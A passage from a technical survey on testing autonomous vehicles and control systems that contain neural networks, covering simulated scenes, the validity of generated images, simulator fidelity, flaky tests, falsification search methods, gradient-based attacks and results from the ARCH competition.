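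The tester can change the scene instead of editing pixels, and have a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of objects and light, redraw it. Quantities with a meaning in the world, such as the time of day or the position of a car, are called semantic parameters. In their experiment on automatic braking, Dreossi and colleagues varied the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. A small change in any of these parameters can alter almost every pixel, but the tester still knows the label because the program placed the car in the scene.

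Three parameters are far easier to search than 1.8 million values, but the restriction has the same drawback as using a small number of control points. The tests will not reveal that a detector fails on wet roads if the tester did not include rain.

| Way of varying the image | What the tester can change | Could the result occur? | Why the tester knows the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels within a norm bound | Every pixel value, slightly | Only through a fault or an attacker with access to the data | The change is too small to see |
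| Object or patch | A limited area, by any amount | If somebody can make it and it works at changing distances and in changing light | The object underneath stays the same |
| Semantic parameters | A few quantities in a scene | If their values are plausible together and the renderer is good enough | The program placed the objects |

### Describing scenes in Scenic

When a scene has more than a few semantic parameters, most combinations of their values make no sense. If a program places two cars at random, independently of each other, it will sometimes put them inside each other, on the pavement or facing the wrong way. Scene-description languages let the tester state which combinations are allowed. The best known is Scenic, which the contract tool ScenicProver builds on.

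A short Scenic program might place our car on a lane, facing along it, and a second car 10 to 25 m ahead, turned by up to five degrees to either side. It might also choose a time between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. and require that our camera can see the second car. Each time the tester runs the program, Scenic picks random values that fit the description, discards any scene that breaks the requirement and passes the rest to a simulator. The tester doesn't have to work out coordinates, because "on a lane" refers to the simulator's road map. Scenic can also describe behaviour over time, such as a second car that brakes when ours comes within 15 m. An aircraft taxiing study, described in a later section, used Scenic to vary the time of day and the clouds.

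A Scenic program defines a probability for every scene it permits. Whoever writes the program chooses these probabilities, so they may not match p(x), the density of conditions in real use. If the program picks times evenly between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., dawn will be as common as noon in the tests, regardless of what traffic is like at dawn.

### What people saw in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella tested whether automatically generated test images are still recognisable and still deserve their original label. They ran five published generators on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and photographs of objects. All the images for a dataset started from the same class, which was 5 for the two digit datasets and pizza for the objects. Every generated image changed the network's answer, so by the usual standard each one counted as a failure. The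 two digit datasets had 100 images per generator and the object dataset had 20.

Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform and had two people judge each image. For the digits, people chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people could label it and set it aside if only one could. They then counted how many valid images still had the original label.

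DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which is trained to produce new images like those in a collection. DeepJanus changes the outline of a digit and redraws it, much as a renderer would, but it had no way to represent photographs.

| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid / kept label | House numbers: valid / kept label | Photographs: valid / kept label |
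|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

The results were worst for the house numbers. A tester who trusted the original labels would have counted all 100 of Sinvad's images as errors. The two people agreed on 74 of the images and considered 67 of those valid, but only about six still showed a 5. In most of the others, the generator had turned the 5 into another digit, so the network may have classified them correctly.

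DLFuzz shows that changing pixels doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct either. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel-based generators they tested don't limit the total change to an image, so small changes can add up. The house-number images are also small and blurry, and people find them hard to read even before any change. Labels stayed correct much more often for large photographs, but that sample was small, with only 20 pizza images per generator.

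Only part of this applies to driving. The study tests whether people can recognise an image, which is a weaker condition than whether the scene could occur. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally altered dog may be easy to recognise and still look nothing like a real photograph. The results therefore mainly show whether an altered image keeps its original label. On the house-number images, DeepXplore preserved the label more often than the other tools, but still lost it in about a fifth of the images that people recognised.

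Showing thousands of images to two people each is impractical, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network that learns to compress and restore the training images, and rejects any image that the network restores badly. The validators agreed with people in 78% of cases on average. They rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black and white but often readable, and accepted every photograph, including Sinvad's jumbles of realistic textures that people didn't recognise as anything. The validators measure whether an image's details resemble the training data, but they don't check its label.

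### Why the simulator matters more for a network

A conventional braking controller receives two numbers, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle. A simulator that calculates both correctly gives the controller the same input it would get on a road, even if it draws the obstacle as a grey box. The simulator has to model the physics correctly, including the tyres and the delay in the brakes, but engineers can measure these on a real car.

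When a network receives rendered images, its output depends on every detail of the rendering, such as the grain of the asphalt, the softness of the shadows and the sensor noise. As with the simple obstacle detector in the first section, tiny shifts in many pixels can change the output if they line up with the network's weights. Random differences between a rendered image and a photograph rarely line up this way, but a renderer's errors are systematic. It may draw every edge slightly too sharp or every shadow slightly too blue, and a consistent pattern like that could line up with the weights.

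The search makes this worse because it runs through thousands of scenes and keeps the ones with the lowest scores. If the renderer draws a few of them badly, for instance when the sun is exactly behind a lorry, the search will tend to select those scenes. An artefact that affects one scene in a thousand could then account for most of the counterexamples.

### The same test in a simulator and on a track

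Stocco and colleagues compared a physical Donkey Car with a simulated copy. The Donkey Car is a 1:16-scale model that follows a lane using a camera and a neural network. The track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They rebuilt the room and track in a simulator from a high-resolution photograph and matched the simulated camera's position, lens and frame rate to those of the real camera.

The study used three published designs for the steering network, but trained each one separately for the simulator and the real track, on 30 laps of human driving in each. It therefore compared six networks, and some of the differences between the simulator and the track may come from the training rather than the surroundings. All six completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

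In normal driving, the steering angles in the simulator and on the track were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position in the lane differed. The real car took a less smooth path, with sharper corrections, and its networks' outputs were more uncertain. A tester looking only at steering angles would have concluded that the simulation was faithful.

To cause failures, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 types of corruption, including blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each, as well as adversarial patterns computed to push the car to one side. They ran 642 tests of one lap each and scored each lap by whether and how early the car left the track, and whether it came back.

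Under the corruptions, the real and simulated cars had the same score in 165 of 285 pairs of laps (58%). The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44. The real car also left the track for good more often, in 191 laps compared with 152. Under the adversarial patterns, the two cars had the same score in 20 of 36 pairs, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. One design, Chauffeur, failed under 8 of the 12 adversarial patterns in the simulator and under none on the track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images makes the patterns less effective.

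So the simulator missed some real failures and produced others that didn't occur in reality, depending on the kind of disturbance. The comparison also favors the simulator, because the fog and the adversarial patterns were digital filters in both settings. The study therefore doesn't show whether simulated fog resembles real fog. With one lap per setting, some of the disagreement may also be due to chance.

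The most worrying failures for a tester are those that don't show up in the simulator. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25. Stocco and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty in the simulator could help to find these failures. They measured uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the answers varied. Running only the tests with above-median uncertainty on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures with about half the work. They set that threshold on the same laps they used to evaluate it, all on one track, so it may work less well elsewhere.

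### Runs that do not repeat

The definition of falsification assumes that the simulator is a function, so the same disturbances x always produce the same run f(x). Many driving simulators don't behave that way. CARLA, a widely used one, is built on a game engine, and *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs with identical starting conditions differed significantly. The differences were larger when vehicles collided or the computer was heavily loaded.

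Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, while *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% for its own tests, depending on what counts as a failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and programs running at the same time among the causes. The system under test can also cause flakiness. One of the paper's examples is a lift controller that assigns lifts by randomised search, so its decisions vary even in a simulator that repeats exactly.

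If a flaky test fails in three runs out of ten, a single run will miss the failure 70% of the time, and five runs will miss it 17% of the time. Flaky tests are probably most common where the robustness value is close to zero, which is the region a search moves toward. There, a car that stops 2 cm from an obstacle in one run may hit it in the next because of a delay of a few milliseconds.

The 2022 study of test selection discarded its flaky tests. That makes sense for producing a clean dataset but seems risky in safety testing. Conditions on real roads don't repeat exactly either, and a scenario that leads to a crash in three runs out of ten deserves attention. It would be better to repeat each flaky test and record how often it fails.

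Another approach is to use a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in more than one simulator and expects the results on which they agree to be more reliable. It also warns that if the search scores its tests in a single simulator and checks them in another only at the end, it may spend its effort refining flaky tests. Results on which the simulators agree may still be wrong, since both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as raindrops on the lens.

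### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Newer simulators rebuild a street from camera recordings instead of drawing it from scratch. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small coloured blobs and fits them to the recorded images. The tester can then move the camera or a car and compute new images. These look much less artificial because the textures and light come from a real street.

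In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) used this method to turn ordinary drives into near-collisions. They started with 53 recorded scenes, picked a car from each and put it on a collision course with the camera car. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a path that a real car could follow. They selected 259 of these for rendering, and 188 passed quality control. Rebuilding a scene took about an hour, but each further test in the same scene took less than three minutes.

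The loss of 71 out of 259 rendered scenes reflects the method's main weakness, which is that the recording shows each car only from certain sides. If the tester turns a car around, its front may have holes or smears where the program had no data to fit. Theocharous and colleagues divided the directions around each car into eight sectors and preferred cars that the cameras had recorded from the required sides. They also ran the finished images through a network that repairs such defects. Some bad images still passed the automatic checks, and a person had to remove them.

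To check whether the inserted cars were recognisable, Theocharous and colleagues measured how often two driving networks, SparseDrive and UniAD, detected them. The networks detected the car in 99.5% and 98.0% of images respectively at 5 to 15 m, but in only 71.8% and 65.0% at 25 to 35 m. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller size of distant cars in the image. This is plausible, but ruling out the rendering as a cause would require the same measurement on real images. The drop matters because the braking car in our example has to detect its obstacle from about 30 m away.

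### Telling a bad picture from a bad detector

Theocharous and colleagues also used detection to filter their scenes, rejecting those in which the inserted car was not reliably detectable. This was reasonable because they wanted to train planners to avoid collisions. For a test of perception, the same filter would be a mistake, because it would discard every scene in which the detector failed on a good picture, which is the kind of failure the tester is looking for.

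One option is to use a judge other than the network under test. It can be a person, as in Riccio and Tonella's study, or a separately trained detector, though a second detector may share the first one's weaknesses. Another option is to render the recorded scene without moving anything and compare the network's outputs on the rendered and real images. If the outputs differ, a failure in an altered scene is weak evidence about the network. This comparison covers only views that the cameras recorded, but rendering defects are most likely in other views.

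A second renderer gives a more independent check. Theocharous and colleagues trained their planners on scenes from one rendering method and measured the effect in a benchmark that uses another, so an improvement there can't come only from the planners adapting to the first renderer's artefacts. A tester can check a single counterexample the same way, by rebuilding the scene in a different renderer and seeing whether the car still crashes.

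Stocco and colleagues checked their generated images by testing whether a network trained on them worked on real ones. They needed the real car's position in the lane, which the car could not measure, so they used one network to make simulated images look like photographs and trained a second to estimate the position from them. On real images of the car at known positions, the second network was off by 2.34 cm on average, about 4% of the width of the track. This shows that the converted images preserved the car's position in the lane, but not that they preserved everything a steering network responds to. A different task would need its own check.

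## Search methods and what they need to know

Once a tester has a simulator and a score, they still have to choose which disturbances to run. The third premise is that the same search methods work for control systems and for networks. Whether they do depends largely on how much the tester learns from each run. Running a black box yields a score. If the tester has a network's weights, one evaluation can also show in which direction to change every input.

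### Searching with the score alone

Simulated annealing starts from a random disturbance and changes it slightly in each round. If the score falls, the search continues from the new disturbance. If the score rises by an amount d, the search accepts the new disturbance with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T shrinks over time. For a score in metres, a change that makes the gap 0.3 m wider has a 74% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 5% chance at T = 0.1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave regions where every small change raises the score but no run fails.

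The cross-entropy method searches with a probability distribution over disturbances. In each round, the tester draws a batch of disturbances from the distribution, runs them all, keeps the few with the lowest scores and refits the distribution to those.

For the braking car, whose gap is 7.5 − 15t metres after a delay of t seconds, the first distribution could be exponential with an average of 0.1 s. Ten draws might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.16, 0.23 and 0.30 s. The three longest delays leave the smallest gaps, at 5.1, 4.05 and 3 m. These three delays average 0.23 s, so the second round uses an exponential distribution with that average. Its longest draws might be 0.32, 0.44 and 0.62 s, and the last is a counterexample with a gap of −1.8 m. A single draw exceeds 0.5 s about once in 150 times under the first distribution and about once in nine under the second. The method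 works here because delays that nearly cause a failure are close to those that do. If a software bug made the car fail only at delays between 0.01 and 0.02 s, the same procedure would move away from the failures.

Bayesian optimisation suits systems that take a long time to simulate. The tester fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is fast to evaluate, to the runs so far. For each untried disturbance, the surrogate gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. The tester then runs a disturbance with a low predicted score, a high uncertainty or some of both, and refits the surrogate. With many inputs the predictions become poor, because a few hundred runs can't cover a space with hundreds of dimensions.

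These methods fix the whole disturbance before the run starts. Reinforcement learning instead trains an adversary program that observes the state of the simulation and picks the next disturbance, with a reward for bringing the run closer to failure. Tree search treats the disturbance as a series of moves in a game. Each branch fixes the input for one more period, and the search spends most of its runs on branches that have produced low scores, while occasionally trying neglected ones. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, combined such a search with a second layer of ordinary numerical optimisation. (Adaptive stress testing, which a later section covers, uses similar methods to look for likely failures.)

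Building a disturbance step by step requires more from the simulator. It must output the state of the surroundings during the run, and for some algorithms it must also be able to continue from a chosen state. Corso and colleagues note that testers who have to treat the surroundings, as well as the system under test, as a black box can't use methods that need this state. Using the state can reduce the number of runs needed. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Kavraki and Vardi, 2024) treats falsification as planning a path for a larger system that contains the one under test. On a simulated car that uses a neural network controller to avoid obstacles, this method outperformed the alternatives tested.

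### What a gradient adds

The usual attack on a network whose weights are available is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin, which is the list of its slopes, one for each input value. The attacker then moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. If a pixel has moved further from its original value than the limit α allows, the attacker sets it back to the limit, a correction called "projection".

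The obstacle detector from the first section had 10,000 pixels, weights of +0.02 or −0.02 and a starting score of 1.5. If each pixel can change by at most 0.01, in steps of 0.004, the score falls to 0.7 after one step and −0.1 after two, so the detector misses the obstacle. A third step would move each pixel 0.012 from its original value, but the projection reduces this to 0.01, and the score ends at −0.5.

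Programs compute these slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. It works backwards through the layers and gives all the slopes together, using about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations. A tester who sees only the score could estimate the slopes by changing one pixel at a time, but that takes 10,000 extra evaluations per step for the simple detector and 1.8 million for the colour image in the last section. Changing many pixels at random together takes fewer evaluations but gives noisier estimates. For a throttle and brake signal described by ten numbers, changing one number at a time takes only ten extra runs, so having the gradient saves far less.

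Run times also differ. A network can usually process an image in a fraction of a second, while *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) mentions industrial models that take hours to simulate once. At one hour each, the 1,500 runs that the competition allows would take about two months. A method that needs thousands of runs may therefore be excellent for attacking a network but too slow for testing the vehicle that contains it.

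### Where gradients stop

If the tester varies the braking car's delay directly, the gradient is ideal. Each extra second of delay reduces the gap by 15 m, so the tester can calculate the critical delay of 0.5 s from any single run. The gradient gives no direction when the delay comes from a camera and the tester varies the height of the sun. As the sun sinks, the detector's margin may fall smoothly in every frame, but the gap depends only on the number of missed frames. The gap drops by 0.75 m with each additional missed frame and stays the same in between, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The tester can lower the margin instead, but that searches for missed frames rather than crashes.

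An ordinary renderer causes a similar problem. At each pixel, it shows whichever object is in front. If a car moves sideways by a fraction of a pixel, some pixels at its edge may switch from car to road, while many others barely change. Most renderers also don't compute slopes. Without them, a tester who has the network's weights can work out how each pixel should change, but not where to put the car to produce that change. Some renderers do compute slopes, and the scenes made of coloured blobs in the last section rely on them, since programs normally use those slopes to fit the blobs to the recordings.

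In a physics engine, contact causes trouble because two cars either touch or pass each other, and the forces change abruptly when they touch. If the engine doesn't repeat its runs exactly, a tester who estimates slopes from small input changes may measure mostly random variation. Discrete mode switches add further jumps. For example, with slightly more throttle, an automatic transmission may change gear later or not at all, which changes the rest of the run.

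Finally, the robustness value itself has kinks, because the moment or the part of the formula that determines the minimum can change.

### Gradients through a steam condenser

In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) tested a system without most of these obstacles, a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The system had no camera or gearbox, and the network's internal functions were smooth. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, and the tester could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01.

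Their method is a grey-box one, since it uses some information about the inside of the system without needing its full equations. The modelling software, Simulink, can supply linearisations, which approximate the closed loop near a given state x and input w as

dx/dt = Ax + Bw,

where the matrices A and B change along the run. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Run the system and find the critical moment t\*, at which the run comes closest to violating the formula, and the critical point z\*, the nearest point where it would do so.
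2. Linearise the closed loop at sampled moments up to t\*.
3. Starting from λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\*, solve dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ backwards in time. Here λ(t) is the slope of half the squared distance to z\* with respect to the state at time t. (Only the plant's own quantities count towards the distance, not the network's memory.)
4. Change the input at each time t by −hBᵀλ(t), where h is the step size, and cut it back to the permitted range. Increase h if the score falls and reduce it otherwise.

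This procedure is close to projected gradient descent. The third step corresponds to backpropagation, except that it runs through the physics as well as the network, and the cut in the fourth step is the projection. Working with one critical moment at a time also avoids the problem that the robustness value is not differentiable everywhere.

The gradient search got stuck when used alone. Starting from a constant flow of 4.00, it reduced the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003 without reaching a failure, and it also got stuck from two other constant starting flows. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined it with random search or simulated annealing, switching to gradient steps after 50 or 30 consecutive runs without improvement. They repeated each search 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds.

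| Search | Trials with a counterexample | Average runs per trial | Average lowest robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.084 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.050 |
| Random with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

The improvement is large, but these numbers come from a single system, and the violations are so small compared with the 0.5-wide pressure band that an engineer might simply widen the band. The method also doesn't apply directly to networks whose activation functions have kinks, including the common ReLU networks. Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest that techniques for systems with mode switches could extend it to these networks.

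### Using the network's activity

FalsifAI also uses information from inside the controller, but it doesn't need gradients. It records which neurons, the network's internal units, are active during a run. Software testers have long measured "coverage", the share of a program's code that their tests execute, and machine learning researchers adapted the idea to neurons. A controller's network runs repeatedly during a single test, so FalsifAI defines eight coverage measures that take time into account. They include measures of whether a neuron stays active for a given duration and of how its activity changes between steps.

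The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the search as two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of input signals and prioritizes those that produced new activity in the network. The inner loop takes a signal from the queue and looks for similar signals with lower robustness values. If a signal's robustness value is below zero, that signal is a counterexample. Otherwise, signals that increase coverage go back into the queue.

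Zhang, Lyu and Arcaini reported in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* that an early version of FalsifAI improved the success rate in preliminary tests on adaptive cruise control. In the full evaluation, which covered three control tasks, six specifications and 18 networks in more than 12,000 runs, FalsifAI outperformed two established falsification methods.

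The approach works even if a renderer or a gearbox blocks the gradient, because it only has to read the network's activity while the simulator runs. However, new activity is only a hint of a failure, since a harmless input may produce new activity and a dangerous one may produce a familiar pattern. FalsifAI therefore still relies on the robustness value to tell which runs are getting closer to a failure.

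### Attacking an imitation

If a system has no usable gradient, the tester can train a model that imitates it and does have one. FlexiFal, the tool by Kundu and colleagues from the first section, does this with a neural network and then attacks the network. It can also use a decision tree instead, and comparing the two shows how much the gradient helps.

The decision tree predicts a run's robustness value from its starting state and input signal, using a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the second throttle value is below 40. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a predicted value, and the conditions along the path describe a region of inputs. FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and simulates the original system on random inputs from that leaf's region. If no run fails, it adds the new runs to its data and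 builds a new tree.

Kundu and colleagues tried both versions on 37 requirements, with ten trials for each and a limit of one hour. The network version found counterexamples for 14 and the decision tree version for 33. Part of the difference arises because the network version can only handle requirements to stay out of an unsafe region. This excluded 13 of the 37, so it succeeded on 14 of the 24 it could attempt.

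Where the network version worked, the attack itself could be fast. Projected gradient descent, the fastest of the four attacks compared, took 0.09 s to find a counterexample on the network imitating an adaptive cruise control system. Checking candidates on the original system took another 0.4 s. The decision tree needed about 1.5 s in total, but that included generating the data and building the tree, whereas the network had already taken half an hour to train. Training took up to 4.3 hours for other systems. A tester can reuse the network for new requirements, so the training time may be worthwhile if there are many.

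The hardest navigation requirement failed in about 0.003% of random runs. The gradient attack found a failure of this requirement in 5 of 10 trials, and its successful trials took about 18 minutes on average. The decision tree found one in all 10 trials, in about two and a half minutes.

The attack transfers, but it wasn't the better method, probably because these systems have few inputs. Gradients save the most work when there are thousands of inputs. With three to a few dozen, a decision tree can already narrow the search well. The decision tree generally needed more simulations than tools from the 2024 competition, but it broke an engine fuel requirement that nearly all of them had failed to break.

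In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) generate a program to stand in for the system, because running many candidate inputs on the real one can take too long.

### Eight tools and no winner

Every year, the ARCH competition gives falsification tools a common set of models and requirements. In 2026, eight tools took part. The teams ran ten trials for each requirement on their own machines, and Khandait and colleagues checked the submitted counterexamples where their validation program supported the model. The table shows some of the results for inputs in a fixed format. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

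| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (tree search) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Transmission: low speed for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Five cars in a row: rules on their spacing | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
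| Pacemaker: number of paced beats | 6 (576) | – | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |
| Levitating magnet with a network controller | 10 (277) | – | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |

Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. Random search beat ForeSee on the pacemaker, GLLMPro on the five cars and Ψ-TaLiRo on the second transmission requirement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, which spread 1,500 simulations over all of a model's requirements, while the others could use 1,500 for each requirement. ForeSee's tree search also differs from the kind described above, because it chooses which part of the formula to target and a numerical optimiser chooses the input.

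CRLFal has the best results in two of the three rows where it appears, and only GLLMPro beats it in the third. Its adversary receives a reward at every step, based on how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so it doesn't have to wait for a score at the end of the run. But its developers reported no results for the pacemaker or the models with network controllers, so its lead may not extend to them.

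GLLMPro asks a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the signals and the scores of earlier runs. GLLMPro broke the first transmission requirement with its first proposal in all ten trials, probably because anyone who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" would try full throttle without braking. These benchmarks have also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Knowledge of the system doesn't guarantee success. Another tool, ATheNA, guides its simulated annealing with an extra score that its developers wrote by hand after studying each model. For the same transmission requirement, this score rewarded high throttle and little braking, but ATheNA failed in all ten trials. On the levitating magnet, it succeeded every time with an average of 53 simulations, the fewest of any tool.

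The magnet's results show that a network in the loop doesn't by itself make falsification difficult. The controller has to bring the magnet to a requested position and hold it there, and the tester varies only the three positions requested in sequence. Every tool that reported results found a violation in all ten trials, as did random search. When the organisers allowed the magnet a larger error, which makes violations rarer, GLLMPro still found one in all ten trials, but ForeSee did so in only five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none.

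The other network benchmark with a physical plant is the steam condenser of Yaghoubi and Fainekos, with the same pressure band and range of steam flow. None of the tools that reported results for it in 2026 found a counterexample. Part-X, a second search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions and estimates how much of it leads to failure. For the condenser, its upper estimate at 95% confidence was 0.0027% of the permitted inputs. If that is right, 1,500 random runs have at most a 4% chance of including a failure. The searches with gradient steps found one in every trial, with fewer than 90 runs on average. However, the gradient search could shape the steam flow freely, while the fixed format divides it into 20 constant segments. The tools that tried the freer format also found no counterexample.

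## Perception errors that do not cause failures

A tester who has a network's weights can produce thousands of misclassified images. The braking car is a counterexample to the fourth premise, that every such component error is a system failure, because it still stops in time after missing as many as ten frames. That car is hypothetical, but researchers have also compared component errors with system failures in simulated vehicles, small robots and production cars.

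### Searching only where an error could matter

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, wanted images that make a whole vehicle break its requirement. They first work out in which situations the classifier's answer makes any difference, using two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither needs an image, because the simulator already knows whether there is a car ahead. The procedure has five steps:

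1. Simulate the vehicle with the perfect classifier from many starting conditions, such as speeds and distances, and note which ones satisfy the specification.
2. Do the same with the classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first step and unsafe in the second. This is the "region of uncertainty".
4. Generate images that fit these conditions, run the real classifier on them and collect the ones it gets wrong.
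5. Simulate the whole vehicle, with its real classifier, on those images. Any run that violates the specification is a counterexample. If there is none, update the region and return to step 4.

Suppose the braking car also has a radar that detects any obstacle within 15 m. With a perfect camera detector, the car starts braking at 30 m and can stop from any speed up to 17.3 m/s. With a detector that misses everything, it starts braking at 15 m and can stop from any speed up to 12.2 m/s. The detector's errors can affect whether the car crashes only between these two speeds, which is the region of uncertainty. Above 17.3 m/s, the car crashes even with a perfect detector. At lower speeds, such as 10 m/s, the radar is enough to prevent a crash, so a tester doesn't need to run the detector on images.

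The first three steps take little computation because they vary a few numbers instead of 1.8 million pixel values. But the boundaries of the region of uncertainty are only approximate, since they come from a sample of simulations. A classifier that is always wrong is also not always the most dangerous. A detector that reports a non-existent obstacle in every frame keeps the car safely parked, while one that does so occasionally makes the car brake hard in moving traffic, a danger the region would leave out.

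### The emergency-braking model

Dreossi and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated car approaching a stationary one. The car starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 m, and the specification is that the distance always stays above zero. A radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the braking system depends on a camera and an image classifier. If the classifier detects a car, the system enters a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver doesn't, the system brakes automatically.

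The classifier can therefore matter only at starting distances above 30 m. The researchers created images of a desert road scene by varying the car's position and the brightness. They ran AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on 1,000 of these images and interpolated between the results to get a simple map of where it fails. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on 8.7% of 300 further images, but they were accurate enough to point to a weakness on dim images with the car near the middle of the road.

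They then ran the whole system on candidates from the region of uncertainty.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Does AlexNet detect the car? | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | No | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | No | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | No | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No | 9.93 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Yes, after moving the car sideways | 9.09 |
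| 31 mph | 56 m | Yes, after moving the car sideways | 12.41 |

The first three rows are crashes. The specification's score is the distance itself, so −24.60 would mean the simulated car is 24.6 m past the point of contact. In the next three rows, the network makes the same mistake but the car stays safe. The margin between the two groups is small. At 25 mph, a missed car leads to a crash from 40 m but not from 45 m.

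The last two rows are the most informative because they repeat two of the crashes at the same speed and distance, but with the other car in a position where AlexNet detects it. Neither repeat ends in a crash, so the perception error caused the original two.

The result also depends on the vehicle. In this model, radar detection at 30 m evidently comes too late at 25 mph. The braking car in our example needs only 12.5 m to stop from that speed, so with the same radar it would be safe despite the missed detection in the image.

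Inception-v3, a newer network, made fewer mistakes on these pictures. One mistake, surrounded by correct classifications, was on a picture with the other car 4.88 m away. The braking system doesn't use the classifier at that distance, so the error changed nothing. The simulated car crashes from 4.88 m at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the network's output. In an attack on the network alone, this picture would count as a success.

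A second model gave nearly the opposite result. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator, and the car braked whenever the network reported one. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. When they ran simulations with images it misclassified, most ended in a collision. This car had no backup radar, so it usually didn't brake when the network missed a cow.

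Each run of the first model also uses only one picture. The test therefore doesn't show whether AlexNet would keep failing to detect the car as the car came closer, and this makes a large difference on a road.

### Patched stop signs

Security researchers have designed printed patches that make detectors overlook a stop sign. They usually reported the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) instead measured whether a car would drive past the stop line.

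They printed full-size signs with patches from three published attacks and filmed them from the road, from 45 m away to 4 m away. They divided this stretch into nine distance ranges and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each range. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's driving software Apollo and standard controllers. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and they deleted it from the detector's output at the measured miss rates. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

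The patches made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector, but the car never ran the stop sign.

A missed detection may not cause a failure, because the planner relies on a tracker's list of objects rather than on single frames. The tracker links detections from one frame to the next and keeps an object on its list through short gaps. With Apollo's settings, it adds an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. To make the car run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the sign off the list until the car is too close to stop.

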